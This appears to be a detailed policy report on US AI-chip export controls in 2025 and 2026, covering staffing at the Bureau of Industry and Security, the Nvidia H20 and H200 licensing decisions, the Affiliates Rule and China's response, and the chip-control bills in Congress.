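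Rockas had asked to see many applications in February, and Kessler later made personal review routine. It is less clear than the February letter suggested that this breaks the law. The regulations give the under secretary a defined role only in appeals, but that doesn't forbid the head of an agency to check the staff's work. Critics have a stronger case on the 90-day limit. Average licence times rose well above their 2023 level in 2025.

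Kessler has also taken a narrow view of when other departments must be involved. In June 2026 the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export controls on the AI company Anthropic's two most powerful models. Kessler told a House committee the next month that the controls had not gone through interagency review and that the rules did not require it, S&P Global (2026) reported.

### The case for Kessler

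White House spokesman Kush Desai told Bloomberg that the bureau was taking a "nimble and hands-on approach" and that the days of "lackadaisically rubberstamping decisions" had ended when Trump took office. At a staff meeting in February 2026, Kessler said there was no pause in licensing and that the agency's figures showed no change in the number of licenses issued. Some attendees said colleagues groaned. The person familiar with the bureau's operations called that account false and said tighter supervision had not caused a backlog.

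Older licensing figures give some support to the charge that BIS rubber-stamped applications. In fiscal year 2023 it approved 85 percent of nearly 38,000 applications, denied 2 percent, and presumably returned most of the rest without a decision. But the denial rate would be low anyway if most applications cover routine goods and exporters seldom apply when they expect a refusal. It is also not obvious why the remedy should be to have one official review everything, including shipments to allies, when the sensitive cases already went to several departments.

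Nazak Nikakhtar, who performed the under secretary's duties for a time in Trump's first term, gave Kessler his warmest defence. She told Bloomberg that he was "a patriot" who understood what national security required, but that "massive geopolitical issues" now framed the relationship with China and there was a time for everything. She praised him for replacing the Biden administration's countrywide chip caps with confidential licence conditions that she considered stricter, set case by case as in the agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

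Her praise is somewhat more credible because her own record is hawkish. *Nominee to head U.S. export controls bureau gives up acting duties* (Freifeld and Alper, 2019) described her as a China hawk whose priorities often put her at odds with industry. She has known Kessler for more than a decade and contributed to the Project 2025 chapter on Commerce. Her argument about the Gulf agreements is hard to test because outsiders cannot compare the confidential conditions with the published caps.

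Christopher Timura and Scott Toussaint, lawyers at Gibson Dunn, argued that exporters could benefit because new officials who are less attached to old practice may be willing to simplify the rules (Timura and Toussaint (2026), in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*). They were advising companies on how to take advantage of the changes, and simpler rules do not necessarily control exports better.

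### How losing an official slows a rule or a licence

A chip rule has to describe a product precisely enough that companies can tell whether theirs is covered, and it has to fit regulations that BIS has amended many times. Someone who wrote the earlier provisions knows which of them a new sentence will affect. Reid Whitten, a trade lawyer, said that even an expert who had never worked hands-on with these regulations would need time to catch up. After a rule is published, companies often call the official who drafted it with technical questions. If that official has left, they have to wait for an answer or guess.

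Meghan Harris, who had worked at BIS and the NSC in Trump's first term, said early in 2025 that the administration wanted a "stronger but simpler" replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule. She expected it to be hard to write without Borman and other experienced rule writers. In May the Commerce Department said it would rescind the rule and replace it. It had not done so by August, and Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that the department had withdrawn its latest attempt at a replacement.

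Staff losses can't be the whole explanation. The administration was also bargaining with China and Gulf states over chips, and it is hard to write rules for a policy that keeps changing. Timura and Toussaint noticed a shift toward shorter, less technical rules, which they expected to continue "by choice or necessity". Harris's prediction is still better evidence than most, because she made it before the delay.

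In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List limits to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Career staff had warned Kessler that the rule would be difficult to implement, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. China cited the rule when it restricted rare earth exports days later, and the administration soon suspended it as part of a trade truce. The person familiar with the bureau's operations disputes that account, including the warning.

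A licensing officer first assesses what the item can do and whether the buyer is plausible. Harder cases go to a division or office director, and then to the other departments. BIS was already short of licensing officers before 2025, and two former officials said it was "one employee deep" in many technology areas. When that one employee leaves, the application goes to someone who knows the product less well, or it waits. At least 15 licensing officers had left by April 2026, and some senior officials were doing two jobs. Kessler then made a final check of applications that had passed the earlier reviews.

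Reinsch expected "a lot of mistakes" as well as delay. These could include blocking harmless sales or approving dangerous ones, and a dangerous approval might not come to light for years.

Kessler's critics include people who want more sales and people who want fewer. Some of the delays hurt the administration's own plans. Nvidia said in mid-July 2025 that the government had assured it of licences for its H20 chip, but BIS had issued none by 1 August. The head of the US-China Business Council, a trade group, said applications for chip-making equipment worth billions of dollars had also stalled.

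Enforcement held up better at first. Lawyers said in May 2025 that the departures had not necessarily led to less enforcement, and Timura and Toussaint later called enforcement "an island of continuity". But subpoenas and settlements often come from cases that agents opened years earlier, so staff losses may take time to affect them. As of August 2025, BIS had also left its export control officer posts in China unfilled.

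### Landon Heid's nomination

Trump nominated Landon Heid in February 2025 to be assistant secretary for export administration, the Senate-confirmed post above Borman's. Heid had worked as a diplomat for five years, including at the embassy in Beijing during the first year of the Covid pandemic. He then joined the staff of the House Select Committee on China and helped set its technology policy. Karen Freifeld of Reuters reported that he was behind the committee's 2024 push to restrict business with Chinese biotechnology companies, including BGI and WuXi AppTec. In January 2025, just before the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, the committee backed strong global licensing of AI technology.

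Heid told the Senate Banking Committee on 10 April that no office was "arguably more central" than BIS to the technology competition with China (Heid, 2025, *Prepared Statement of Landon J. Heid*). He called export controls longstanding and bipartisan, and said the Biden administration had followed Trump's lead on Huawei when it restricted chips. He was more specific in his written replies to Elizabeth Warren (Heid, 2025, *Questions for Mr. Landon Heid*), where he said BIS should update its controls frequently and promised to work to keep China from getting American AI technology by import or remotely. Warren also asked whether he would ever take a company off the Entity List, or relax controls on a technology like semiconductors, at Xi Jinping's request. The ZTE case was a precedent for this, and Heid answered "No".

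Heid's answer on Russia was much softer. Warren asked when it would be right to relax export controls on Russia, and whether he agreed that lifting the arms embargo would be inappropriate while Russia threatened Ukraine. He replied that export controls were one of many foreign policy tools and that BIS should use them in line with the President's policy. This made his firm "No" about Xi less reassuring, because an official who defers to the President on Russia may have to do the same on China.

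The committee approved Heid on 6 May by 13 votes to 11, along party lines. Warren criticised him for refusing to rule out lifting the controls aimed at Russia's war effort, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Export Admin Nominee Advances, Eyes Frequent Updates to Export Controls*. That was the only objection on record, and Democrats who favoured strict limits on China voted against a nominee who shared that view.

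The vote is weak evidence that Democrats had softened on China, because they seem to have cared less about a nominee's views on chips than about who had nominated him. In July the committee split 13 to 11 again on David Peters, Trump's choice to run Export Enforcement. Warren called him "woefully unprepared", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Nominee, Advanced by Senate Panel, Commits to 'Vigorous' Enforcement* (2025). Forty-five senators had also voted against confirming Kessler.

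Heid's nomination then went on the Senate's calendar and stayed there without a vote, according to Congress.wiki, an unofficial tracker. Trump withdrew it in September. Neither Heid nor the White House replied when Freifeld asked why. McGuire, the former State Department expert, called the withdrawal "very concerning" and feared that it meant weaker limits on technology sales to China. His fear had some basis, because the administration had reversed its restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip in July. But Heid was by then on the NSC staff, which would be unusual if his views had become unwelcome. No public evidence establishes why Trump withdrew the nomination.

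### Who has run Export Administration since

Steven Haines took over on an interim basis, and his background does not suggest a turn toward Beijing. He speaks Mandarin and had worked on China at the State Department and the Pentagon. During a short posting to BIS in 2021 and 2022, he researched Chinese organisations involved in hypersonic weapons as candidates for the Entity List, according to the résumé he gave the Senate. The administration soon chose him for a different Commerce post, and he was sworn in on 3 June 2026 (International Trade Administration, *Steven Haines Sworn In as Assistant Secretary of Commerce*, 2026).

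Trump's next nominee was Abby Warren (not the senator), the Commerce Department's deputy general counsel for AI and technology. By her hearing on 23 July 2026, Export Administration had been without a Senate-confirmed head since Kendler left in January 2025. In her *Opening Statement of Abby Warren* (2026), she emphasised the rule of law, managing a large organisation and working with other departments. She spoke of "adversaries" and "strategic competitors" but never mentioned China, whereas Heid's statement had been almost entirely about China. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, did mention it, announcing in the Senate Banking Committee's *Chairman Scott* (2026) that the President's nominees would "Counter China".

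## From the H20 ban to the H200 sales, April 2025 to mid-2026

While BIS was losing its senior staff, the administration changed chip policy several times, often without publishing a regulation. It dropped the AI Diffusion Rule with a press release, stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China by writing to the company, and allowed sales of the far stronger H200 with a social media post. A president can reverse a promise made in a post more easily than a published rule, which binds every seller until BIS publishes another one.

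### The AI Diffusion Rule, abandoned in 2025 and repealed in 2026

BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to comply with it in full. It argued that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with the dozens of countries in the middle group. That month, however, BIS also warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate export controls, according to *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), an alert from the Washington law firm Miller & Chevalier.

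BIS announced the repeal in a press release, which could not legally remove the rule, so the rule stayed in the regulations and BIS did not enforce it. This worked for the caps on chip sales, since no exporter wanted to obey them. But the rule also restated some of BIS's older guidance, and companies could not tell whether those parts still applied. A year later, in May 2026, BIS had to remind exporters that the earlier licence requirements were still in force, including the one for companies with headquarters in China.

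BIS planned to formally repeal the AI Diffusion Rule by the end of September 2026, but the repeal took effect on 19 November, 18 months after the announcement, as part of a new rule on remote access. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. It kept a licence exception for companies that manufacture advanced chips and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for such chips.

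The November rule is much narrower than the one it replaced. It has no worldwide caps, but it adds a licence requirement for five countries where BIS sees a risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt. Sellers also need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. About 760 H200s reach that threshold.

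BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Export Administration normally does that work. BIS may no longer have had enough people to do it, or the White House may have wanted someone else in charge.

### The H20 ban and its reversal

On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and five days later said the requirement would last indefinitely. The stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. BIS can impose a requirement like this by writing to a single company, without publishing anything.

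The H20's total processing performance (TPP) was under the 2023 limits, so the government based the new requirement on memory bandwidth and the speed of data exchange with other chips, which TPP doesn't measure. The requirement covered any chip that matched the H20 on either one.

Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20s, which it had built for China, and for parts it had promised to buy. According to Alpha Spread, a site that republishes company results, Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, could not ship another $2.5 billion, and expected to lose $8 billion of sales in the next. Nvidia had reason to stress its losses because it wanted the ban lifted, but the charge is in its accounts. Other buyers did not make up for the lost Chinese sales. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia later sold some of the stock elsewhere, for a benefit of $180 million.

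The reversal came three months later, on 14 July, when Nvidia said the government had assured it of licences, though BIS published no rule. The next day Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the official responsible for the controls, gave two reasons in a CNBC interview. He said the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that selling it would get Chinese developers hooked on American technology. He also said the sales were part of a deal with Beijing over rare earth magnets. These became the main rival explanations of the whole policy.

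Licences took longer. Fortune reported that the first were issued in July, but Nvidia's annual report gives the month as August, which fits the delays at BIS that summer.

### The 15 percent deal

In August 2025 the administration announced that Nvidia and its rival AMD could sell certain AI chips to approved Chinese buyers if they gave the government 15 percent of the proceeds. Trump told reporters that he had first asked for 20 percent. He described the H20 as obsolete and the payment as a good deal for the country.

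The arrangement had a weak legal basis. The Constitution forbids Congress to tax exports, and the 2018 export control law bars BIS from charging a fee for considering a licence application. The administration could argue that the companies had agreed to pay, but the agreement is hard to call voluntary because the government could refuse them licences. At the end of August, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors that the government had not published a regulation implementing the deal.

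Nvidia made only about $60 million from H20s under the August licences, so a 15 percent share would be about $9 million. By then the main obstacle to sales was Beijing. At the end of July China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia shipped no H20s to Chinese customers in the quarter to July 2025 and left them out of its next forecast because of "geopolitical issues", according to Fortune (2025). Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, still called China a $50 billion opportunity.

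### Trump allows the H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump posted that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China, with 25 percent going to the United States. He said he had told Xi Jinping, who had responded positively, and that the policy would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers. The deal excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and the forthcoming Rubin generation. Some members of Congress were soon working on bills to block the sales.

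The post had no legal force until mid-January 2026, when two measures gave it some. A BIS rule changed how the agency judges licence applications, and a presidential proclamation put a 25 percent tariff on a narrow class of advanced chips, including the H200.

The tariff solved the August deal's legal problem. H200s are made in Taiwan and would not normally pass through the United States on their way to China. The licences require an inspection on American soil before delivery, so Nvidia has to import the chips and pay the tariff before it can export them. The government collects its 25 percent as an import tariff, to which the ban on export taxes does not apply. Nvidia (2026) told investors that it had not been able to pass any of this cost on to its customers.

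### What the January 2026 rule requires

Sellers still need a licence for every sale, but BIS no longer presumes denial if the chip, the seller and the buyer all meet certain conditions. It considers those applications case by case and can still refuse them.

The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The memory limit covers part of what the 2023 formula left out.

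The H20 scores 2,368 (296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, times 8) and the H200 scores 15,832. Nvidia advertises a server with eight Blackwell B200 chips at 72,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 9,000 trillion per chip. That figure assumes that the chip skips multiplications by zero, which doubles its nominal speed. BIS does not count this doubling, so the B200's rate is 4,500 trillion and its score is 36,000 (4,500 × 8).

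| Chip | TPP | Compared with the 2023 limit (4,800) | Compared with the 2026 limit (21,000) | Memory bandwidth (limit 6,500 GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | About half | 11 percent | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 3.3 times | 75 percent | 4,800 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 7.5 times | 1.7 times | 8,000 |

The gap between the H20 and the H200 made the December decision a much bigger step than the July one. The Blackwell B200 fails the tests for processing power and memory bandwidth, but a chip with half of each would score 18,000 and 4,000 and would pass. A separate condition, that the chip must already be on sale in the United States, stands in the way of a cut-down Blackwell for China. Trump's exclusion of Blackwell therefore depends partly on what Nvidia chooses to sell in the United States.

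The volume cap limits the total TPP of a product that a company ships to China to half the total TPP of the same product that it ships to US customers. For a single model, that means at most one chip for China for every two sold in the United States. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s to American customers, it could sell 500,000 to China. Those 500,000 would have the processing power of about 220,000 B200s. The cap could permit very large sales of a popular chip, and BIS relies on the seller's own figures to apply it.

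Sellers must also certify that there is enough supply for American buyers and that making chips for China will not take factory capacity from American orders. This was probably easy for the H200s Nvidia already had, since it reported a $0.4 billion charge for surplus H200 stock and purchase commitments in its filing for the quarter to July 2026. Certifying a large new production run would be harder, because Nvidia also reported supply constraints on its newer systems.

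An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips to confirm their performance. This guards against a seller shipping something stronger than the licence allows, but it does not track chips after delivery.

BIS relies on the buyer for that. The buyer must have security procedures, screen customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and not use the chips for military or intelligence purposes. These conditions are the hardest to enforce, because checking them means inspecting Chinese data centres, and American officers need the Chinese government's cooperation to do so. Inspections are harder still if BIS has not filled its vacant officer posts in China. A buyer that broke the conditions would risk losing future supplies, but that would be little deterrent if it expected Beijing to cut them off anyway.

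### How many H200s reached China

The US government granted the first licence in February 2026, for what Nvidia described as "small amounts" to specific customers. By May BIS had cleared sales to more than ten Chinese companies, but Beijing had not formally approved the imports, according to MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026). TNW's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia shipped the first chips during the quarter that ended on 26 July.

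Nvidia's quarterly accounts do not give the number of H200s it shipped. The company told investors that it had shipped a fraction of what its licences allowed, because the Chinese government restricted the sales, and that the shipments made up less than 1 percent of its $89.0 billion data-centre revenue. The H200s therefore brought in less than $890 million. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, Nvidia would have shipped fewer than 36,000 chips, and the true number could be far lower. The 25 percent tariff on them would come to at most about $220 million if customs valued the chips at their selling price.

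This seems to conflict with the $7.9 billion of revenue from China and Hong Kong that Nvidia reported for the quarter in the same accounts, almost twice as much as a year earlier. But Nvidia assigns revenue by the location of the direct customer's headquarters, so sales to a Chinese company that builds servers for buyers in other countries count as China revenue. The year-earlier figure was already $4.0 billion, even though Nvidia shipped no H20s to Chinese customers that quarter. The $7.9 billion also includes gaming and workstation products, but some of it almost certainly came from data-centre products, because Nvidia's worldwide revenue from everything else was only $7.2 billion. The accounts don't show where those products ended up, which is the question behind the November 2026 rule on remote access.

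On 17 November Nvidia reported record revenue of $115.8 billion for the third quarter of fiscal 2027 and forecast $130 billion for the next quarter, still assuming no sales of data-centre processors to China (secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026)). Its revenue had more than doubled in a year without the Chinese market that the December decision was meant to open.

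### The Affiliates Rule

The administration's strongest new control on Chinese companies in 2025 was based on ownership. Before then, Entity List limits applied only to the organisations and addresses on the list, so a listed company could set up a subsidiary under another name and keep buying until the End-User Review Committee found the subsidiary and voted to add it. BIS therefore had to name more than 100 Huawei affiliates individually in 2019 and 2020.

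The Affiliates Rule, which BIS published on 30 September 2025, automatically extended the limits to any foreign company in which listed organisations own at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly. It also applied to affiliates of companies on a separate list of military buyers and of certain sanctioned people and companies. BIS borrowed the 50 percent test from the Treasury Department, which had long used it for financial sanctions.

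Suppose company A is on the Entity List and owns stakes in several companies that are not:

| Company | Owners | Does the rule cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| B | A owns 60 percent | Yes |
| C | B owns 50 percent | Yes, because the rule covers B, although A's share of C through B is only 30 percent |
| D | A owns 30 percent, another listed company owns 20 percent | Yes, because their shares add up to 50 percent |
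| E | A owns 49 percent | No, but the stake is a warning sign that the seller must look into |

Under the rule, exporters have to do most of this research. A seller that knows a customer has a listed owner, but not the size of the stake, must find out or apply for a licence. This was expensive for companies, but it saved a short-staffed agency work, at least in detecting evasion, because one regulation covered what would otherwise have taken thousands of separate listings. The rule would not have caught every evasion. For instance, it would have covered the phone brand Honor only if listed organisations still held at least half of it after Huawei sold it.

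China responded on 9 October. Its commerce ministry announced that foreign companies would need a licence to export goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. China dominates the supply of these metals, which are used in magnets, electronics and weapons. The ministry also adopted its own 50 percent ownership test. The measures closely copied the American system, since they claimed control over goods made abroad with Chinese materials, much as the foreign direct product rule does with American technology.

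Beijing cited the Affiliates Rule as a provocation, but its officials probably already had such far-reaching regulations ready rather than drafting them in ten days. The rule may have affected the timing more than the content.

Trump then threatened an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods. He met Xi in South Korea on 30 October, and the two governments agreed to a truce. China suspended the October restrictions for a year, and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule from 10 November 2025, after six weeks in force.

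During the suspension, Entity List limits again applied only to listed companies, and the committee stopped adding new ones. Miller & Chevalier counted no additions in the first half of 2026. Either problem alone would have been less serious, because new listings could have partly made up for the suspended rule.

The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, when the rule would have returned automatically. Four days earlier, BIS filed *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), a notice signed by Kessler that extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 and left the rule's text unchanged. BIS had not yet considered the public's comments on the rule but said it would do so in later rulemaking, so exporters still do not know whether the rule will return in its 2025 form.

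DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) presented the extension as part of the trade truce, and China's response supports this. On 9 November its commerce ministry extended its suspension of export restrictions on 16 American organisations, also for two months. The ministry said this carried out an agreement from the two sides' eighth round of trade talks, according to *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. China had imposed those restrictions in April 2025, months before the Affiliates Rule existed. The two governments were trading restrictions that had no particular connection except that both had become useful in the talks.

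### Bargaining chips or dependence

Many critics of the administration think it turned security controls into bargaining chips. Their best evidence is the Affiliates Rule, which BIS introduced to stop diversion and suspended six weeks later, after China threatened to cut off rare earths, although the risk of diversion had not fallen. In July 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also described the H20 ban as a negotiating chip that the administration had used in talks with Beijing. Miller & Chevalier, which represents exporters, observed that the government was increasingly using export controls for foreign policy rather than mainly for national security.

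The case for such bargaining is that China's rare earth restrictions threatened American factories, including arms makers, and that refusing to trade any control for relief might have left the United States less secure. But Beijing has learned that this threat can get a rule suspended, so it has a reason to use it against other controls.

The H200 decision fits this account less well. The Chinese government itself held up the sales, which would be odd if they were a concession to Beijing. The administration also tightened the rules on remote access within two weeks of extending the truce, which officials determined not to offend China would be unlikely to do.

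The administration says it allows the chip sales to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Most AI developers write software for Nvidia's chips using CUDA, the company's programming platform, and switching to another maker's chips means rewriting code and retraining engineers. The administration argues that if Chinese companies can buy a good Nvidia chip, they will stay on the American platform, and Huawei will lose the revenue and demanding customers it needs to improve its own chips. American companies would keep the best chips for buyers elsewhere. The White House made a version of this case in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, which called for exporting American AI hardware, models and software, though only to countries willing to join an American alliance.

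The argument has some force if Huawei has spare capacity, because each H200 sold in China may then replace a Huawei chip. If Huawei can already sell everything it produces, the H200s add to China's total computing power without reducing Huawei's sales. Chinese developers could then use American chips for their hardest work while the government keeps directing other orders to domestic suppliers.

Beijing's resistance to H20 and H200 purchases suggests that Chinese officials also believe American chips create dependence, and want to avoid it. But that resistance means the policy of selling them has hardly had a chance to work. H200 sales are below 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, so the licences have not tied Chinese developers to American technology or given China much extra computing power.

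Shipments could rise quickly, since Nvidia already holds licences for more chips than it has shipped, and Beijing can lift its restrictions whenever it wants the rest. The administration could still revoke those licences or restore the Affiliates Rule, but it could not recover chips Nvidia had already delivered.

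## Bills, votes and letters in Congress, 2025 to October 2026

Members of both parties in Congress tried to write chip export limits into law, where a president cannot lift them alone, while the administration was changing policy by press release, private letter and social media post. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved several of their bills almost unanimously, but none of the main ones had become law by the end of October 2026.

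Trump signed one modest export control bill into law in August 2025, the month of the 15 percent deal with Nvidia and AMD. It requires BIS to report to Congress every year on licence applications and enforcement. The House had passed it by voice vote and the Senate by unanimous consent, according to *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025), an entry on the bill-tracking site Congress Docket. The law gives Congress more information about BIS's approvals but does not limit them.

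Five other bills would have done more:

| Bill | What it would do | Lead sponsors | Furthest vote | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Make chipmakers serve US buyers before buyers in China | Banks (R), Warren (D) | Senate, inside a defence bill that passed 77–20 | Dropped from the 2026 defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let BIS control the renting of chips over the internet | Lawler (R) | House, 369–22 | Waiting in the Senate since January |
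| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of the best chips to China for a time and let Congress review others | Mast (R); Banks (R) in the Senate | House committee, 42–2 | Proposed for the Senate's 2027 defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Require location checks on exported chips | Huizenga (R), Foster (D); Cotton (R) in the Senate | House committee, no recorded opposition | Proposed for the Senate's 2027 defence bill |
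| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict chip-making equipment for China | Baumgartner (R) | House committee | Proposed for the Senate's 2027 defence bill |

### The GAIN AI Act and the 2026 defence bill

The GAIN AI Act would have required companies seeking a licence to export advanced chips to certify that they gave American customers priority, according to Baker Botts' *"America First" for AI Chips*. They would have had to fill outstanding American orders first, and could not have offered foreign buyers a better price.

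Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, called the bill "simply an American first amendment". His Democratic partner, Elizabeth Warren, said it would keep startups from being "forced to wait in line behind China's tech giants". The bill gave each party a reason to support it that had little to do with whether selling chips to China was dangerous. Microsoft and Amazon, which buy Nvidia's chips in large numbers, supported it, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it.

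The Senate passed its defence bill for fiscal 2026, which included the GAIN AI Act, by 77 votes to 20 on 9 October 2025. The vote is weak evidence of how senators viewed the chip provision, because they did not vote on it separately. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reports that it went through in a manager's package, a bundle of amendments that the bill's managers consider uncontroversial. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had urged Senate Republicans in September to drop the provision, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), and their decision to keep it is better evidence of their views.

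The House had already passed its own defence bill, 231 to 196, without the GAIN AI Act, the Chip Security Act or the Remote Access Security Act (Akin's *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions* (2025)). Negotiators from the two chambers then had to reconcile their bills. The White House sided with Nvidia and lobbied against the GAIN AI Act, according to a Bloomberg story republished as TTNews' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, spoke to reporters outside the Speaker's office in Washington on 3 December. The negotiators left the act out, days before Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China.

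The GAIN AI Act probably didn't fall out of the defence bill only because it was missing from the House version, since the White House and Nvidia opposed it. The FIGHT China Act, which would limit American investment in Chinese military technology, was also in the Senate bill but not the House bill, yet sources told Nextgov/FCW that they expected negotiators to include it (*Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips*, 2025).

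Senator Jim Banks later said the January 2026 rule on H200 sales had taken in the core principles of his GAIN AI Act (*Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The rule does require sellers to certify that American buyers have enough supply. But BIS can suspend it, as it did the Affiliates Rule, while only Congress could have repealed the GAIN AI Act if it had become law.

### The Remote Access Security Act

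The 2018 export control law covers goods that move between countries or from one owner to another within a country, so it does not cover a Chinese company renting Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. The Remote Access Security Act would add "remote access" throughout the law, so that BIS could require a licence for such rentals if the Commerce Secretary found a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, said in the floor debate, "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either" (Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026)).

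The Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 51 to 0, and the House then passed it on 12 January 2026. Democrats voted 202 to 0 in favour and Republicans 167 to 22, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of January 12, 2026* (2026).

The 22 votes against the bill are weak evidence of Republican views on chips, because 20 of the 22 opponents also voted against the next bill, on trade with African countries, a few minutes later (Congressional Record, 2026). Many of them belong to a group on the party's right that often votes against bills the leadership brings up quickly.

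The two parties agreed on the text but gave different reasons. Gabe Amo of Rhode Island, who managed the debate for the Democrats, blamed Trump for rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule without replacing it and accused him of "auctioning off our chips to the highest bidder". The Republicans who spoke described a loophole that the Chinese Communist Party was exploiting, and none criticised the administration.

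The bill would give Commerce a power but not require the department to use it, although Amo told the House that the bill "demands" action by the administration. Commerce would have to keep two committees informed about planned regulations but would not need their approval.

The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls. Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) lists no action after 13 January, and the bill was still pending in November. BIS issued a remote access rule that month without needing the bill, because the rule controls shipments of chips and so falls under the existing 2018 law.

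### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025. The bill would ban sales of chips above a set performance level to China and other countries of concern. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said this would keep out Nvidia's Blackwell chips for at least two years. Sales to those countries of chips between that level and a lower one, such as the H200, would need a licence, which Congress could block by passing a joint resolution.

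Mast modelled this on Congress's review of foreign arms sales. The president can veto a joint resolution, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to stop the sale. Meeks, who would have preferred a ban on H200 sales, described the effect as delay, review and oversight.

The committee approved the bill on 21 January 2026 by 42 votes to 2, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Republicans Andy Barr of Kentucky and Rich McCormick of Georgia voted no. Darrell Issa, a California Republican, voted "present", which counts for neither side.

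Issa, Barr and McCormick had all voted for the Remote Access Security Act nine days earlier. The most likely reason they treated the two bills differently is that the remote access bill gives the administration a new power, while this one lets Congress interfere with a power the administration already has. Issa gave this reason himself, saying "Congress is not a good regulator." He wanted the review to come at the start of the licensing process so that it would not hold up production. Barr and McCormick did not speak at the meeting, so their motives are a guess.

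Sacks publicly opposed the bill, endorsing a post on X that said it "handicaps" Trump in dealing with China and that "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staff were behind it. Mast replied that Sacks was free to advise Trump to sell H200s, but "I advise the opposite". However, the executive branch was not united against the bill. Mast said he had used technical assistance from the administration in rewriting it.

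At the same meeting, Amo proposed adding a statement, which would have had no legal force, that H200 sales to China endanger national security. The committee rejected it along party lines, with Mast arguing that it would "disregard" the security conditions that the bill placed on sales. This less noticed vote shows the limits of Republican dissent better than the 42 to 2 vote, because Republicans who were willing to have Congress review the sales would not put on record that the President's decision was dangerous. In December, Meeks had introduced a bill to ban H200 sales outright, which the committee had not taken up.

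Banks sponsored the Senate version, which cuts the ban on the most advanced chips to 18 months. Before licensing weaker chips, Commerce would have to certify to Congress that the sale would not reduce American supply, use up factory capacity, break rules on buyers or help anyone gain unauthorised remote access. It would also have to license each sale separately. Banks's summary does not mention letting Congress block a licence by joint resolution, the strongest part of Mast's bill.

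### Location checks and the April 2026 package

Huizenga and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, lead the Chip Security Act in the House. Legis1, a site that tracks legislation, counted 17 Republican and 13 Democratic supporters. The bill would give Commerce 180 days to require that advanced chips have a way to verify their location before they are exported. BIS has very few officers abroad, so location data from the chips would help it detect some diversion it would otherwise miss.

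The chip security bill dates from May 2025, and committee leaders had not taken it up by August, according to Axios' *Trump draws GOP criticism on Nvidia AI chip deal* (2025). The committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others with diverting Nvidia chips to China. Representative Bill Huizenga's press release *UNANIMOUS* gives the vote as 42 to 0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote and mentions no opposition.

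The Chip Security Act was an easy bill for Republicans to support. Huizenga said in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that it supported Trump's AI Action Plan and that the administration had helped draft it.

On 22 April the committee advanced a package of export control bills. IANS's *US House panel clears 20 measures to curb China's chip ambitions* (2026) puts the total at 20. In its *Action Alert* (2026), FDD Action, an advocacy group that favours strict controls, had asked members to vote for 15.

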